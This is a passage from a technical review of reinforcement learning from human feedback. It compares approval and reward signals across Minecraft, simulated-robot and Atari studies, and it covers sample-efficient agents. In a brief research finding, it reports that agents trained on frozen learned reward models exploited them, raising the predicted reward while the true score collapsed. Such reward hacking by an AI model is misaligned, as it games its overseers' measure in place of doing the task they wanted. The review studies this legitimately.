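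The study doesn't show that approval was faster than reward, because no agent learned from a reward. In the navigation task, even an agent moving at random would sometimes bump into the block, so a reward-driven agent might not have needed long. For the patrol, Arumugam and colleagues argue that an obvious reward would fail, because an agent that earns points at each corner and loses them for crossing the middle would just stand in a corner. Difficulty writing a reward is a good reason to use approval, but a better reward exists for this task, such as one point for each degree of clockwise progress close to the wall, so a comparison would have been possible.

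### Advice in a maze

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained agents in mazes and compared learning from both human-style feedback and the task's reward with learning from reward alone. The feedback was advice about what to do next, as in interactive imitation learning. A program that knew the best action everywhere gave the advice in place of a human.

Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, used a copy of Minecraft that they had built themselves. The agent had to find an object, which was worth 100 points, and lost a point for each step. A reward-driven network estimated the value of each action, and a component called the arbiter decided whether to follow the network, follow the adviser or try something at random. When it wasn't exploring, the chance of turning to the adviser depended on the network's current error l compared with its largest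 error so far:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 − ln √(l/l_max)).

The agent always asked when the error was at its maximum, and roughly 30% of the time when the error had fallen to 1% of that. In the full version, the arbiter also relied less on an adviser who often disagreed with the network.

On an easy map, the advice made no difference. On a harder map with more and deeper dead ends, agents with accurate advice learned faster and much more reliably. Agents without it sometimes found a good route by luck, but often ran out of time. This fits the earlier comparison of the tree and the corridor, because an agent takes longer to discover a mistake in a deep dead end. When the advice was right only half the time, no better than chance for a yes-or-no answer about each action, the agents did about as well as without it.

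In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, Frazier and Riedl (2019) made the problem harder by building a map in which many places look alike. An agent between two tall hedges sees nearly the same picture at every point, so it can't easily tell how far it has come. The agent had to pass through the hedges to reach a character on the far side, and it received intermediate rewards for entering and leaving them. The adviser gave advice either 5% or 1% of the time.

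The agents with advice learned much faster than the agent with reward alone. That agent was still struggling after hundreds of episodes, even though it had 1,500 actions per episode instead of 1,000. The best method kept following each piece of advice for two more steps, so one instruction to go north carried the agent further through the confusing stretch. Frazier and Riedl suggest that the adviser served as the agent's memory.

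Advice with an accuracy of 50% was still better than none. There were four possible actions, so that is well above chance, and the result need not contradict that of Lin and colleagues.

Giving this much advice would have tired a person. When advice was frequent, the agents received about 75 pieces per episode, or nearly 19,000 over 250 episodes. At one second each, that is more than five hours of work, not counting the time spent watching. The advice saved environment steps, but Deep COACH's trainers gave fewer than 100 signals for their much easier tasks. Neither maze study tested human advisers, whose mistakes would be less random than the program's because a person could be consistently wrong about the same place.

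### Tasks without a score

The BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions tested learning from human feedback on things people do in Minecraft. According to the proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers deliberately chose tasks with no reward function and wanted to encourage efficient use of human feedback. An existing sister competition about finding diamonds had a reward function and focused on using fewer environment steps.

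The four tasks were to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a village house. Teams could use any method. People watched pairs of videos and decided which agent had done better. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks. They also retrained the leading agents, allowing up to ten hours of live human feedback during retraining.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams used the live feedback. The winning team, KAIROS, trained a navigation policy on the recordings, used about 82,000 labelled images to train a classifier to recognise scenes, and wrote rules for most of the rest. For example, a script ended the episode when the classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave. Obsidian, which came second, only imitated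 the recordings. The top three scores were so close that a second round of judging might have changed their order.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, tried a learned reward but had no time to collect human comparisons. It generated comparisons automatically instead, assuming that a person's play is always better than the agent's and that later clips are better than earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these preferences correctly but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation alone. A model can learn to distinguish a person's play from a clumsy agent's without learning what makes a good waterfall, and real human judgments might have worked better.

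In 2022, the organisers encouraged teams to start from VPT, an OpenAI model that could already move around in Minecraft, and provided over 600 hours of recordings. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winners, GoUp, combined VPT with object detectors and hand-written scripts. The runner-up's agent searched the recordings for the situation most similar to its own and copied what the person had done there. The third-placed team improved on ordinary imitation.

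| Team or player | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert humans | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | VPT, object detectors and scripts | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying from similar situations | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Improved imitation | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Plain imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | Reward learned from comparisons | −0.38 |
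| Random agent | | −1.35 |

The two teams that worked on learning from human comparisons scored slightly below plain imitation. This is weak evidence against learning from comparisons, since KABasalt, one of the two, spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with reinforcement learning software, and both teams won research prizes for their ideas. None of the prize-winning teams trained an agent on live approval of single actions, so the competitions don't show how well that would have worked.

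In Minecraft, demonstrations can supply far more data than human judgments. The game runs at 20 steps per second, so 600 hours of recordings contain about 43 million examples of what a person did in a given situation. In ten hours, people could make about 9,000 comparisons if each took four seconds, as with the Atari clips. Judgments are more useful where demonstrations are lacking, such as in situations the players never met. But in 2022 even the best agent was still far below human level, and much of its lead came from rules its makers had written for these four tasks.

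### Helping someone build a house

More recent work has trained agents to build alongside a person and work out what she wants from what she does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which the person has a house in mind and the assistant doesn't know which one. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change, but the assistant doesn't see these points while it is helping. If it builds the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the others on that level too.

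There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If they were all equally likely, identifying the right one would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers. The assistant can infer the height of a whole wall from one broken block only because houses are regular and it has learned this from other houses. This is close to Christiano's argument that an agent with a good model of the world needs few judgments, though here the model covers only houses.

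The assistant learned with a simulated builder, a program trained by imitation. During this training, the computer had the plan, so it could calculate the points and reward the assistant after every action. Even so, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly learned to help. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward, which also depends on the builder's actions and on a plan the assistant can only guess. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict rewards and the builder's actions separately, then uses these predictions to plan ahead.

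| Assistant | Share of house completed | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

These figures come from tests with the simulated builder on new houses. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. Nobody had to press a button to approve or disapprove, because the assistant could tell what people wanted from their ordinary building and corrections. But its training required knowing the finished house block by block, and no such plan exists for a scenic waterfall.

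## How far can comparisons of short clips stretch human time?

Christiano and colleagues (2017) needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time to train an agent on a simulated robot or an Atari game. The agents learned only from people's comparisons of short clips, without ever seeing a score. Later methods need far fewer comparisons, at least when a program does the judging, but most still need a great many environment steps.

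### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes at the same time, so the agent doesn't wait for a person's answer before taking its next step. In the first, the agent plays and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a model supplying the reward for each step. In the second, people compare pairs of 1- to 2-second clips of the agent's play and choose the better one. They can also call a tie, and if they say they can't tell, the program discards the pair. The third process keeps refitting the reward model to people's answers and passes the updated model to the agent.

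The model predicts a reward for each step, adds up the rewards in each clip and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between the totals into the probability that a person will pick a given clip. If it gives 0.04 to each of the 25 steps in one clip and 0 to each step in the other, the totals are 1 and 0, and the probability that a person will pick the first clip is 73%. If the person picks the second, training lowers the reward for steps like those in the first clip and raises it for steps like those in the second. One answer doesn't show which of the 25 steps mattered, but a kind of step that keeps appearing in the clips people pick ends up with a high reward. The researchers also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious.

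People made comparisons more often early in training, when the agent's behaviour was changing fastest. In Atari, they first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. The rate of comparisons then fell to about half its initial level after five million steps and a tenth after 45 million.

The judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions for Atari were to play the game for five minutes, then pick the clip in which "better things happen", without worrying about how the agent had got into its situation. They were judging what happened in the clip rather than what it would lead to, so their answers were closer to reward than to approval. The agent had to work out any consequences that took longer than two seconds.

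### 700 comparisons for a robot, 5,500 for a game

Most of the eight simulated robots had to move to the right, some of them without falling over. Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task, which take 35 to 60 minutes to make, did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simulated judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers were 50% to 100% as useful as simulated ones.

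The researchers also used comparisons to teach behaviours that have no obvious reward function. One agent learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and another learned to run on one leg from 800, each in under an hour of human time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and evaluated the results by watching videos.

Each Atari game took 5,500 human comparisons. A comparison covers at most 50 steps, so people saw no more than 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about half a percent. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen and hid the signal that a game had ended, because the agent might otherwise have learned from those instead of from the comparisons.

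The table compares agents trained by the simulated judge with agents trained on the true score. The approximate scores come from a follow-up by researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which doesn't cover Space Invaders.

| Game | Compared with training on the true score | Score with 3,300 comparisons | Score with 5,500 comparisons |
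|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Equal or close | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pong | Equal or close | 20 | 20 |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower | 800 | 1,200 |
| Q*bert | Close in the end, but slower | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Breakout | Never caught up | 20 | 20 |
| Space Invaders | Never caught up, but often passed the first level | – | – |
| Enduro | Both had difficulty learning | 0 | 0 |

In most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because people made mistakes, different contractors disagreed, and contractors worked in bursts, so that too many answers covered the same stage of training. The agent trained by people clearly failed at Q*bert, never getting past the first level,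 perhaps because short clips of the game can be confusing. The researchers trained only one agent per task with human judges, so some of the differences between tasks could be luck.

### When people taught better than the score

In Enduro, the agent has to pass other cars, which it rarely does by driving at random. People tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the true score.

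A learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one because it also rewards what usually comes before success. Suppose people compare clips of two moves in the five-square corridor. They prefer clips that end at the door, and those clips always pass through square 3. The model therefore gives some reward for reaching square 3, so the agent gets useful feedback before it reaches the door. This is a form of reward shaping, but without the formula that guarantees it is safe. The same effect may explain why agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better on the robot tasks than those trained on the true reward.

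An agent can do well at Enduro without human judgment if it uses a different algorithm. DQN, an older algorithm, did about as well as the human-trained agent by learning from the true score, and Ibarz and colleagues later scored about 1,600 by combining DQN with a simulated judge. People also outdid the simulated judge with the Ant robot, but this was because the researchers had instructed them to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

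People's attempts to help can also backfire. Ibarz and colleagues found human judges better than simulated ones in Beamrider but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but this trapped it in repetitive, unproductive behaviour.

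### Why people have to keep answering

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, using simulated answers. Collecting all the answers at the start worked especially badly. In Pong, for example, it produced agents that kept the ball in play without trying to score. When no answers are collected later, the reward model has to extrapolate to everything the agent meets after the start, and the agent may pursue whatever the model overrates.

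A trained reward model isn't safe to reuse either. Ibarz and colleagues took the models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. They found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. When people are still comparing clips during training, they can see such behaviour and mark it down. Persistent failures of this kind occurred only with frozen models.

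The judges have to be available throughout training. In runs with human judges, Ibarz and colleagues collected new answers about every six hours. At that pace, a full run lasts around ten days, although the judging takes only about nine hours.

On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more answers for the same result. The model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, their answering time grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues chose about the length where this growth began, to limit the time people spent getting oriented and watching extra frames.

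The researchers also tested whether exact scores were more useful than comparisons. A program gave the model the true total reward of each clip, which contains more information than a choice between two clips. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that their totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

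### Few judgments, many steps

Arumugam and colleagues, who developed Deep COACH, objected that the method still needs millions of environment steps, even with only hundreds or thousands of human answers. They suspected that learning directly from people's feedback could take fewer steps but chose not to test this on Atari.

Christiano and colleagues thought that methods like COACH, in which the agent learns only while a person is watching, couldn't work for games that take thousands of hours of experience. Deep TAMER needed only 15 minutes for Bowling, but that game wasn't among the seven in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, so the two methods have no results on the same game.

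Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with the $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as labour. This reasoning doesn't hold for a physical robot, which would need more than five weeks without a break to take 50 million steps at the Atari agents' speed.

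### Adding an expert's recordings

This method fails in some games because the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained agent keeps dying near the start, so people can't convey much by choosing between two clips of its play. Comparisons are also a slow way to communicate. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person conveys only a few hundred bits an hour this way.

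To solve this, they began with recordings of an expert game tester, three to nine episodes per game. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, then played the game itself while people compared clips as before. It continued to imitate the expert while maximising the learned reward. In some runs, the program also generated extra comparisons by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and always marking the expert's as better.

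Adding recordings of expert play typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. In Q*bert, an agent with recordings and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. At the researchers' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the agent without recordings needed about nine hours of human time, while the agent with them needed roughly three (an hour and a half of judging and 84 minutes of expert play). However, the expert had to be good at the game, while the judges only had to recognise good play.

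Agents trained on comparisons alone had made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. With recordings, they could learn both games, and they improved greatly in Hero. The next table gives scores for agents that had the recordings and 6,800 simulated comparisons, plus the automatically generated ones. The agents in the third column had the same recordings and the true score.

| Game | Recordings and comparisons | Recordings and true score | Expert's average |
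|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |

Montezuma's Revenge was learnable, but the agent still scored less than a tenth of what the expert did. Recordings can also hold an agent back, as in Enduro, where the expert was mediocre and agents trained without the recordings did better. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent worse than plain imitation unless the program also generated answers to comparisons from the recordings.

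### Better use of the agent's own experience

Later researchers mostly tested their methods on simulated robots. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two changes to the 2017 method. The first is that the agent explores for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question, with a reward that grows the further it gets from situations it has already met. The first clips then show a range of movements instead of random twitching, so the first answers are more informative.

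PEBBLE also lets the agent reuse old experience by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. The 2017 agents learned only from recent play, because the rewards attached to older steps came from an outdated model. If people's answers show that dragging a leg is bad, PEBBLE lowers the reward for all the leg-dragging in the agent's memory, and the agent can learn from it without any new steps or judgments.

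With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward counterpart even with 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also taught a robot to do a backflip with 50 of the researchers' own judgments, while the 2017 study used 900. Researchers in both studies assessed the resulting backflips by eye, so eighteenfold probably overstates the saving.

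Lee and colleagues found that the agent learned more from judgments of longer clips than from judgments of single steps. But the simulated judge compared single steps by their immediate reward, not their long-term value, so this result isn't evidence against learning from approval.

PEBBLE still needed many answers on harder tasks. It took 2,500 to learn to open a window with a robot arm and 25,000 to learn to open a drawer. At four seconds each, 25,000 answers take about 28 hours.

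### Letting the model fill in answers

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) obtained more training data from the same number of human answers. Its reward model predicts the answers for pairs of clips that nobody has judged. When the model gives a prediction a probability above 99%, or 99.9% on some tasks, the program trains the model on that prediction as if it were a human answer. This pushes the model to separate good clips from bad ones more clearly, and collecting the unjudged clips takes no human time.

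SURF also trims judged clips. If a person prefers one clip to another, she will probably still prefer it when both are slightly shorter or start a little later, so each answer yields many training examples. SURF cuts both clips to the same length because the model adds up rewards and would otherwise tend to score the longer one higher.

On the window task, SURF needed 400 answers, about a sixth of PEBBLE's 2,500. In a walking task with only 100 answers, each technique helped on its own, and combining them worked best. But results may depend on the environment. Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different way of learning from unjudged clips in Atari and got little improvement and less stable training. They suspected that rewards in Atari change too abruptly between similar pictures. SURF did work on camera images of simulated robots, whose movements are smoother.

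### Learning from earlier tasks

An agent that has already learned about windows and drawers shouldn't need to learn from scratch that reaching the handle is useful for opening a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks before asking anyone about a new one.

They didn't simply train the model to do well on the ten tasks. Their method looks for starting weights from which a few training updates produce a good reward model for any of them. If ψ stands for the weights and L for the prediction error on task i, the method minimises

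L₁(ψ − α∇L₁(ψ)) + L₂(ψ − α∇L₂(ψ)) + …

where each term is the error left after one update on that task, and α is the size of the update. When new answers arrive, the program goes back to these starting weights and fits all the answers for the new task again. Continuing from the latest weights worked less well, because the agent's behaviour changes and the best reward model changes with it.

On six robot-arm tasks that the model hadn't seen, the method used a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum number of answers and still matched an agent trained on the true reward in five. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few answers. A twentyfold reduction would cut a task that had taken 25,000 answers to 1,250, which a person could give in under an hour and a half.

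The total leaves out the comparisons from the ten earlier tasks. A program generated these from known reward functions, so they took no human time, but a laboratory without such functions would have to get them another way. Hejna and Sadigh suggest using recordings of agents that can already do the earlier tasks, and assuming that an agent trained for a task does it better than agents trained for other tasks. The saving also depends on how similar the tasks are. Learning to open a window is good preparation for opening a door, but would probably help little with a backflip.

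### Choosing what to ask

Choosing which pairs of clips to ask about has often saved little human time. One method selects pairs for which several reward models make different predictions. In 2017 it hurt performance on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice in Atari games. In PEBBLE, it helped with a four-legged robot but not with two simpler ones. Hejna and Sadigh also criticised earlier methods of this kind as not much more efficient in practice than choosing pairs at random.

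In the theoretical cases where badly chosen pairs waste the most comparisons, the options were very far apart, and two random clips of the same agent are presumably rarely that different. Disagreement between models is also a rough guide to what matters, since the models may disagree about situations a competent agent would never enter.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, try to avoid such questions. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps without rewards, and their algorithm, SURE, decides which steps to label. They prove that the agent's shortfall from the best policy is at most

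(a term for gaps in the recordings) + c · √(average of σ² over the steps the best policy takes),

where σ is the uncertainty about a step's reward and c depends on the number of labels and the discount factor. Labels can't fill gaps in the recordings, so they should reduce uncertainty where the best policy goes.

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so SURE uses one learned from the labels so far. It selects steps that are uncertain and can lead to the situations that policy values most, and it repeats this after each new label. In a maze, it would request a label for an unfamiliar shortcut to the goal before an unfamiliar dead end. With few labels, the agents performed almost as well as agents with every step labelled. But each label was the exact reward, which people can't provide, so the result doesn't show how many human comparisons SURE would save. If good recordings already exist,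 SURE needs no more environment steps.

### Ratings instead of choices

A choice between two bad clips can't show that both are bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, have people rate one piece of behaviour at a time, for instance as bad, neutral or good. Their method, R4, takes one example from each class, ranks the examples by predicted reward and compares the ranks with the ratings. If people rated three examples 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is

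((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67.

Training changes the rewards until the order is right. R4 doesn't assume that "good" is as far above "neutral" as "neutral" is above "bad", or that all good examples are equally good.

Thirty ratings, split evenly among three classes, order 300 pairs, while thirty comparisons order only thirty. But most of those 300 pairs are redundant. A three-level rating carries at most 1.6 bits and a choice between two options carries at most one, so the ratings provide much less than ten times as much information.

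R4 changes its rating classes during training to allow for people's rising standards. It starts with several classes for poor attempts and merges them into a single low class once better behaviour appears. On several simulated robots, R4 matched or outperformed earlier methods that used ratings or comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues also tested it with human participants on two robot tasks. The participants' ratings varied a lot from person to person, but R4 still outperformed an earlier rating method, and the participants reported little mental effort. Because that test compared R4 with another rating method, it doesn't show whether rating takes less human time than comparing.

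### How many of the answers came from people?

Programs gave the answers in nearly all the comparisons behind these savings. Several of the studies also ran separate, usually smaller, tests with people.

| Study | Main result | Judge in that comparison | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Human time typically halved | Mostly a program | Contractors, with full and half the number of answers |
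| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 1,400 answers did better than 2,100 | Program | The researchers, 50 to 200 answers per behaviour |
| Park and colleagues (SURF) | 400 answers instead of 2,500 on one task | Program | None in the main experiments |
| Hejna and Sadigh | 20 times fewer answers | Program | Human users |
| Zhang and colleagues (SURE) | Few labels nearly as good as all | True rewards | None in the main comparison |
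| Kharyal and colleagues (R4) | As good as or better than earlier methods | Program | Participants in a study of two tasks |

The simulated judges made no mistakes, whereas the contractors in the 2018 Atari study got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found that errors at this rate made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Such errors could also matter more for SURF, which trains on its own predictions and might repeat a person's mistake across many unjudged clips.

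## Do approval-based agents still beat reward-driven ones in games?

Deep TAMER learned the Atari game Bowling from fifteen minutes of human approval and scored 180. Reward-driven agents now score about 260 out of a possible 270, but they need thousands of times as many steps. After two hours of play, a reward-driven agent can now outscore people in about half of a standard set of other Atari games. When researchers have given both kinds of learner the same task, the best agents have usually learned from both human feedback and the game's reward.

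### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Warnell and colleagues compared Deep TAMER with reward-driven agents by clock time. A faster simulator lets a reward-driven agent fit more practice into the same fifteen minutes, while an agent that learns from a person can't learn faster than that person can judge. Counting environment steps removes this effect but leaves out the person's time. Agents matched on one of these measures usually differ widely on the others, so a good comparison has to report clock time, environment steps, and human time.

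The agents also differ in computing power and pretraining. Deep TAMER ran on a consumer laptop, while many later reward-driven agents play many copies of a game at once. But Deep TAMER had a pretrained image encoder, whereas the agents it was compared with had to learn to interpret the screen while learning the game.

Knowledge is the hardest thing to equalise in these comparisons. Warnell and colleagues point out that trainers understand the task from the outset, and they expect this to shorten training drastically. A reward-driven agent has to discover that there is a ball and that it knocks over pins, which a trainer already knows. Deep TAMER's lead therefore comes partly from approval as a training signal and partly from the trainer's prior knowledge. Researchers could separate the two by writing the same knowledge into a reward, for instance with points for lining up with the pins, and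 training a reward-driven agent on it. Some of the maze experiments below come close to doing this.

### Bowling since 2017

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) lists 69 as the best earlier score on Bowling under standard test conditions. The paper's method, Go-Explore, reached 260. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has met, treating screens that look the same at low resolution as one situation. It picks a promising situation from the archive, restores the simulator to exactly that point and tries random actions from there. If it reaches a new situation, or finds a better route to a known one, it saves the route in the archive.

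After opening a bowling game with two strikes, an ordinary agent would have to bowl them again each time it wanted to experiment with the third frame, but Go-Explore can restart from that frame repeatedly. A policy then learns from the best routes, with some randomness added to the game so that it can't just memorise a list of moves. Restoring a saved game is a large advantage that a physical robot wouldn't have, though Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a version that returns to earlier situations by playing.

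DeepMind's Agent57, presented the same year, was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. It trains 32 policies that differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards, and a controller chooses which one plays. It needed 78 billion frames, or 41 years of play at Atari's normal 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) cut this to 390 million frames, or 75 days, with a successor called MEME.

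Much of MEME's improvement comes from faster credit assignment. Agents like these update their estimate for one situation using their estimate for the next, so the effect of a reward spreads to earlier situations step by step. For stability, they usually take the second estimate from an older, frozen copy of the network, which slows this spread. MEME uses the current network instead. It skips an update only if the current estimate has already moved far from the old copy's and the update would push it further away. Removing this feature lowered MEME's performance more than removing any other. MEME also trains all its policies on every recorded stretch of play, whichever policy produced it.

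The table shows scores on Bowling. Atari researchers often count frames, and these agents act once every four frames, so 200 million frames are 50 million steps.

| Agent | Average score | Environment steps | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | about 180 | 18,000 | 15 minutes |
| MEME | 262 | 50 million | 39 days |
| Agent57, early in training | 34 | 250 million | 6 months |
| Go-Explore | 260 | 2.5 billion | 5 years |
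| MuZero | 260 | 5 billion | 11 years |
| Agent57, fully trained | 240 | 22.5 billion | 48 years |

MuZero, also from DeepMind, learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. Its score comes from the paper *Agent57* (2020), which gives 251 for Agent57 and 161 for an average person. An agent that acts at random scores 23, so after 250 million steps Agent57 had learned almost nothing about Bowling.

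MEME used about 2,800 times as many steps as Deep TAMER, but it probably needed fewer. Kapturowski and colleagues list no score for it before 50 million steps, and it may well have passed 180 long before then. More practice didn't always help. In a version of the test where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its last action, MEME averaged 265 after 50 million steps and 213 after 250 million, with large differences between runs.

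### Two hours of play

MEME and its rivals had as much practice as they needed. The Atari 100k test instead limits an agent to 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates this to 1.85 hours of play, about as long as a person would need to become reasonably good.

Games score on very different scales, so researchers convert each score to

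(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which gives 0 for random play and 1 for an average person. On Bowling, Deep TAMER's 180 would be (180 − 23) / (161 − 23), or 1.14, and MEME's 262 would be 1.73.

The mean over 26 games can mislead because a high score on one very easy game can make up for several failures. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced an agent called BBF, whose scores in the paper work out to 7.1 on Boxing and 0.14 on Alien. The median is a better guide to how an agent does on a typical game.

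| Agent | Main way of saving steps | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER (2019) | Replay | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Learned model and search | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF (2023) | Large network, heavy replay, self-supervision | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Learned model and search | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| Controlled bootstrapping (2026) | Several networks, replay, resets | 1.80 | 1.05 |

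The figures for both versions of EfficientZero come from *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), and the last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). The agent in the last row has the best median of the 12 compared in that paper, but the comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2, whose median is higher. Progress has slowed since 2021, when EfficientZero outscored people in 14 of the 26 games. BBF did so in 12, and the agent in the last row in 14. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of only 0.93 for another new agent.

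An agent that outscores people after 100,000 steps has used less than six times as many steps as Deep TAMER did on Bowling, so the gap is no longer necessarily a factor of thousands. However, Bowling isn't one of the 26 games in the test, which don't require advanced exploration or memory, according to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026). Kapturowski and colleagues criticise the small budget for encouraging researchers to focus on such games, and doubt that some of the others can be learned from scratch in so few steps. Bowling could be one of those, because its reward is late and misleading.

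### How reward-driven agents came to need fewer steps

The simplest way to save steps is to learn from each one more often. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF at its best updates eight times per step, or 32 times as often. With so many updates on so little data, a network starts to overfit and learns new things more slowly. BBF therefore resets parts of its network from time to time and relearns from stored play. The 2026 agent with controlled bootstrapping resets only the layers in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest.

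Self-supervision lets an agent learn more from steps that bring no reward. BBF also learns to predict its own compressed description of upcoming screens. In Bowling, the score doesn't change while the ball rolls down the lane, but such an agent would still learn from every frame how balls move.

A world model predicts both what the environment will do and what reward will follow. The agent can then practise in games simulated by the model, or use the model to try out moves before choosing one, as EfficientZero V2 does at every step. This takes extra computing, and the practice is less useful when the predictions are inaccurate.

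BBF also starts with an easier credit assignment problem. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that BBF's discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 during training. A reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at first and 74% by the end, so the agent learns about near consequences before distant ones. The same overview ranks the larger network as BBF's most important feature, followed by heavier replay.

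Making BBF's network larger doesn't help by itself. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened it to about five times its size, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They averaged the middle half of all results, which reduces the effect of games like Boxing. When they instead trained five networks of the original size and averaged their value estimates, the score rose to 0.96, but this took eight times as much computation. To save computation, they limited every agent to two updates per step. With the usual eight, BBF scores 1.045 in the comparison of 12 agents, so more replay may well improve it with less computation than more networks would.

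Agents that need fewer steps often take longer to train. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) found that BBF and EfficientZero V2, whose designers weren't trying to save clock time, do poorly when judged by it.

Most of these techniques would work just as well with human feedback. Deep TAMER already had a replay memory and a pretrained encoder, although simpler ones. Comparing a 2017 approval-based agent with a 2026 reward-driven agent therefore measures nine years of progress in neural networks as much as the difference between approval and reward.

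### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known reward-driven agents in Minecraft have worked on finding a diamond, a much harder task than walking around a small room, as Deep COACH did. To find a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and dig deep underground. This takes a skilled player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps at the game's normal speed.

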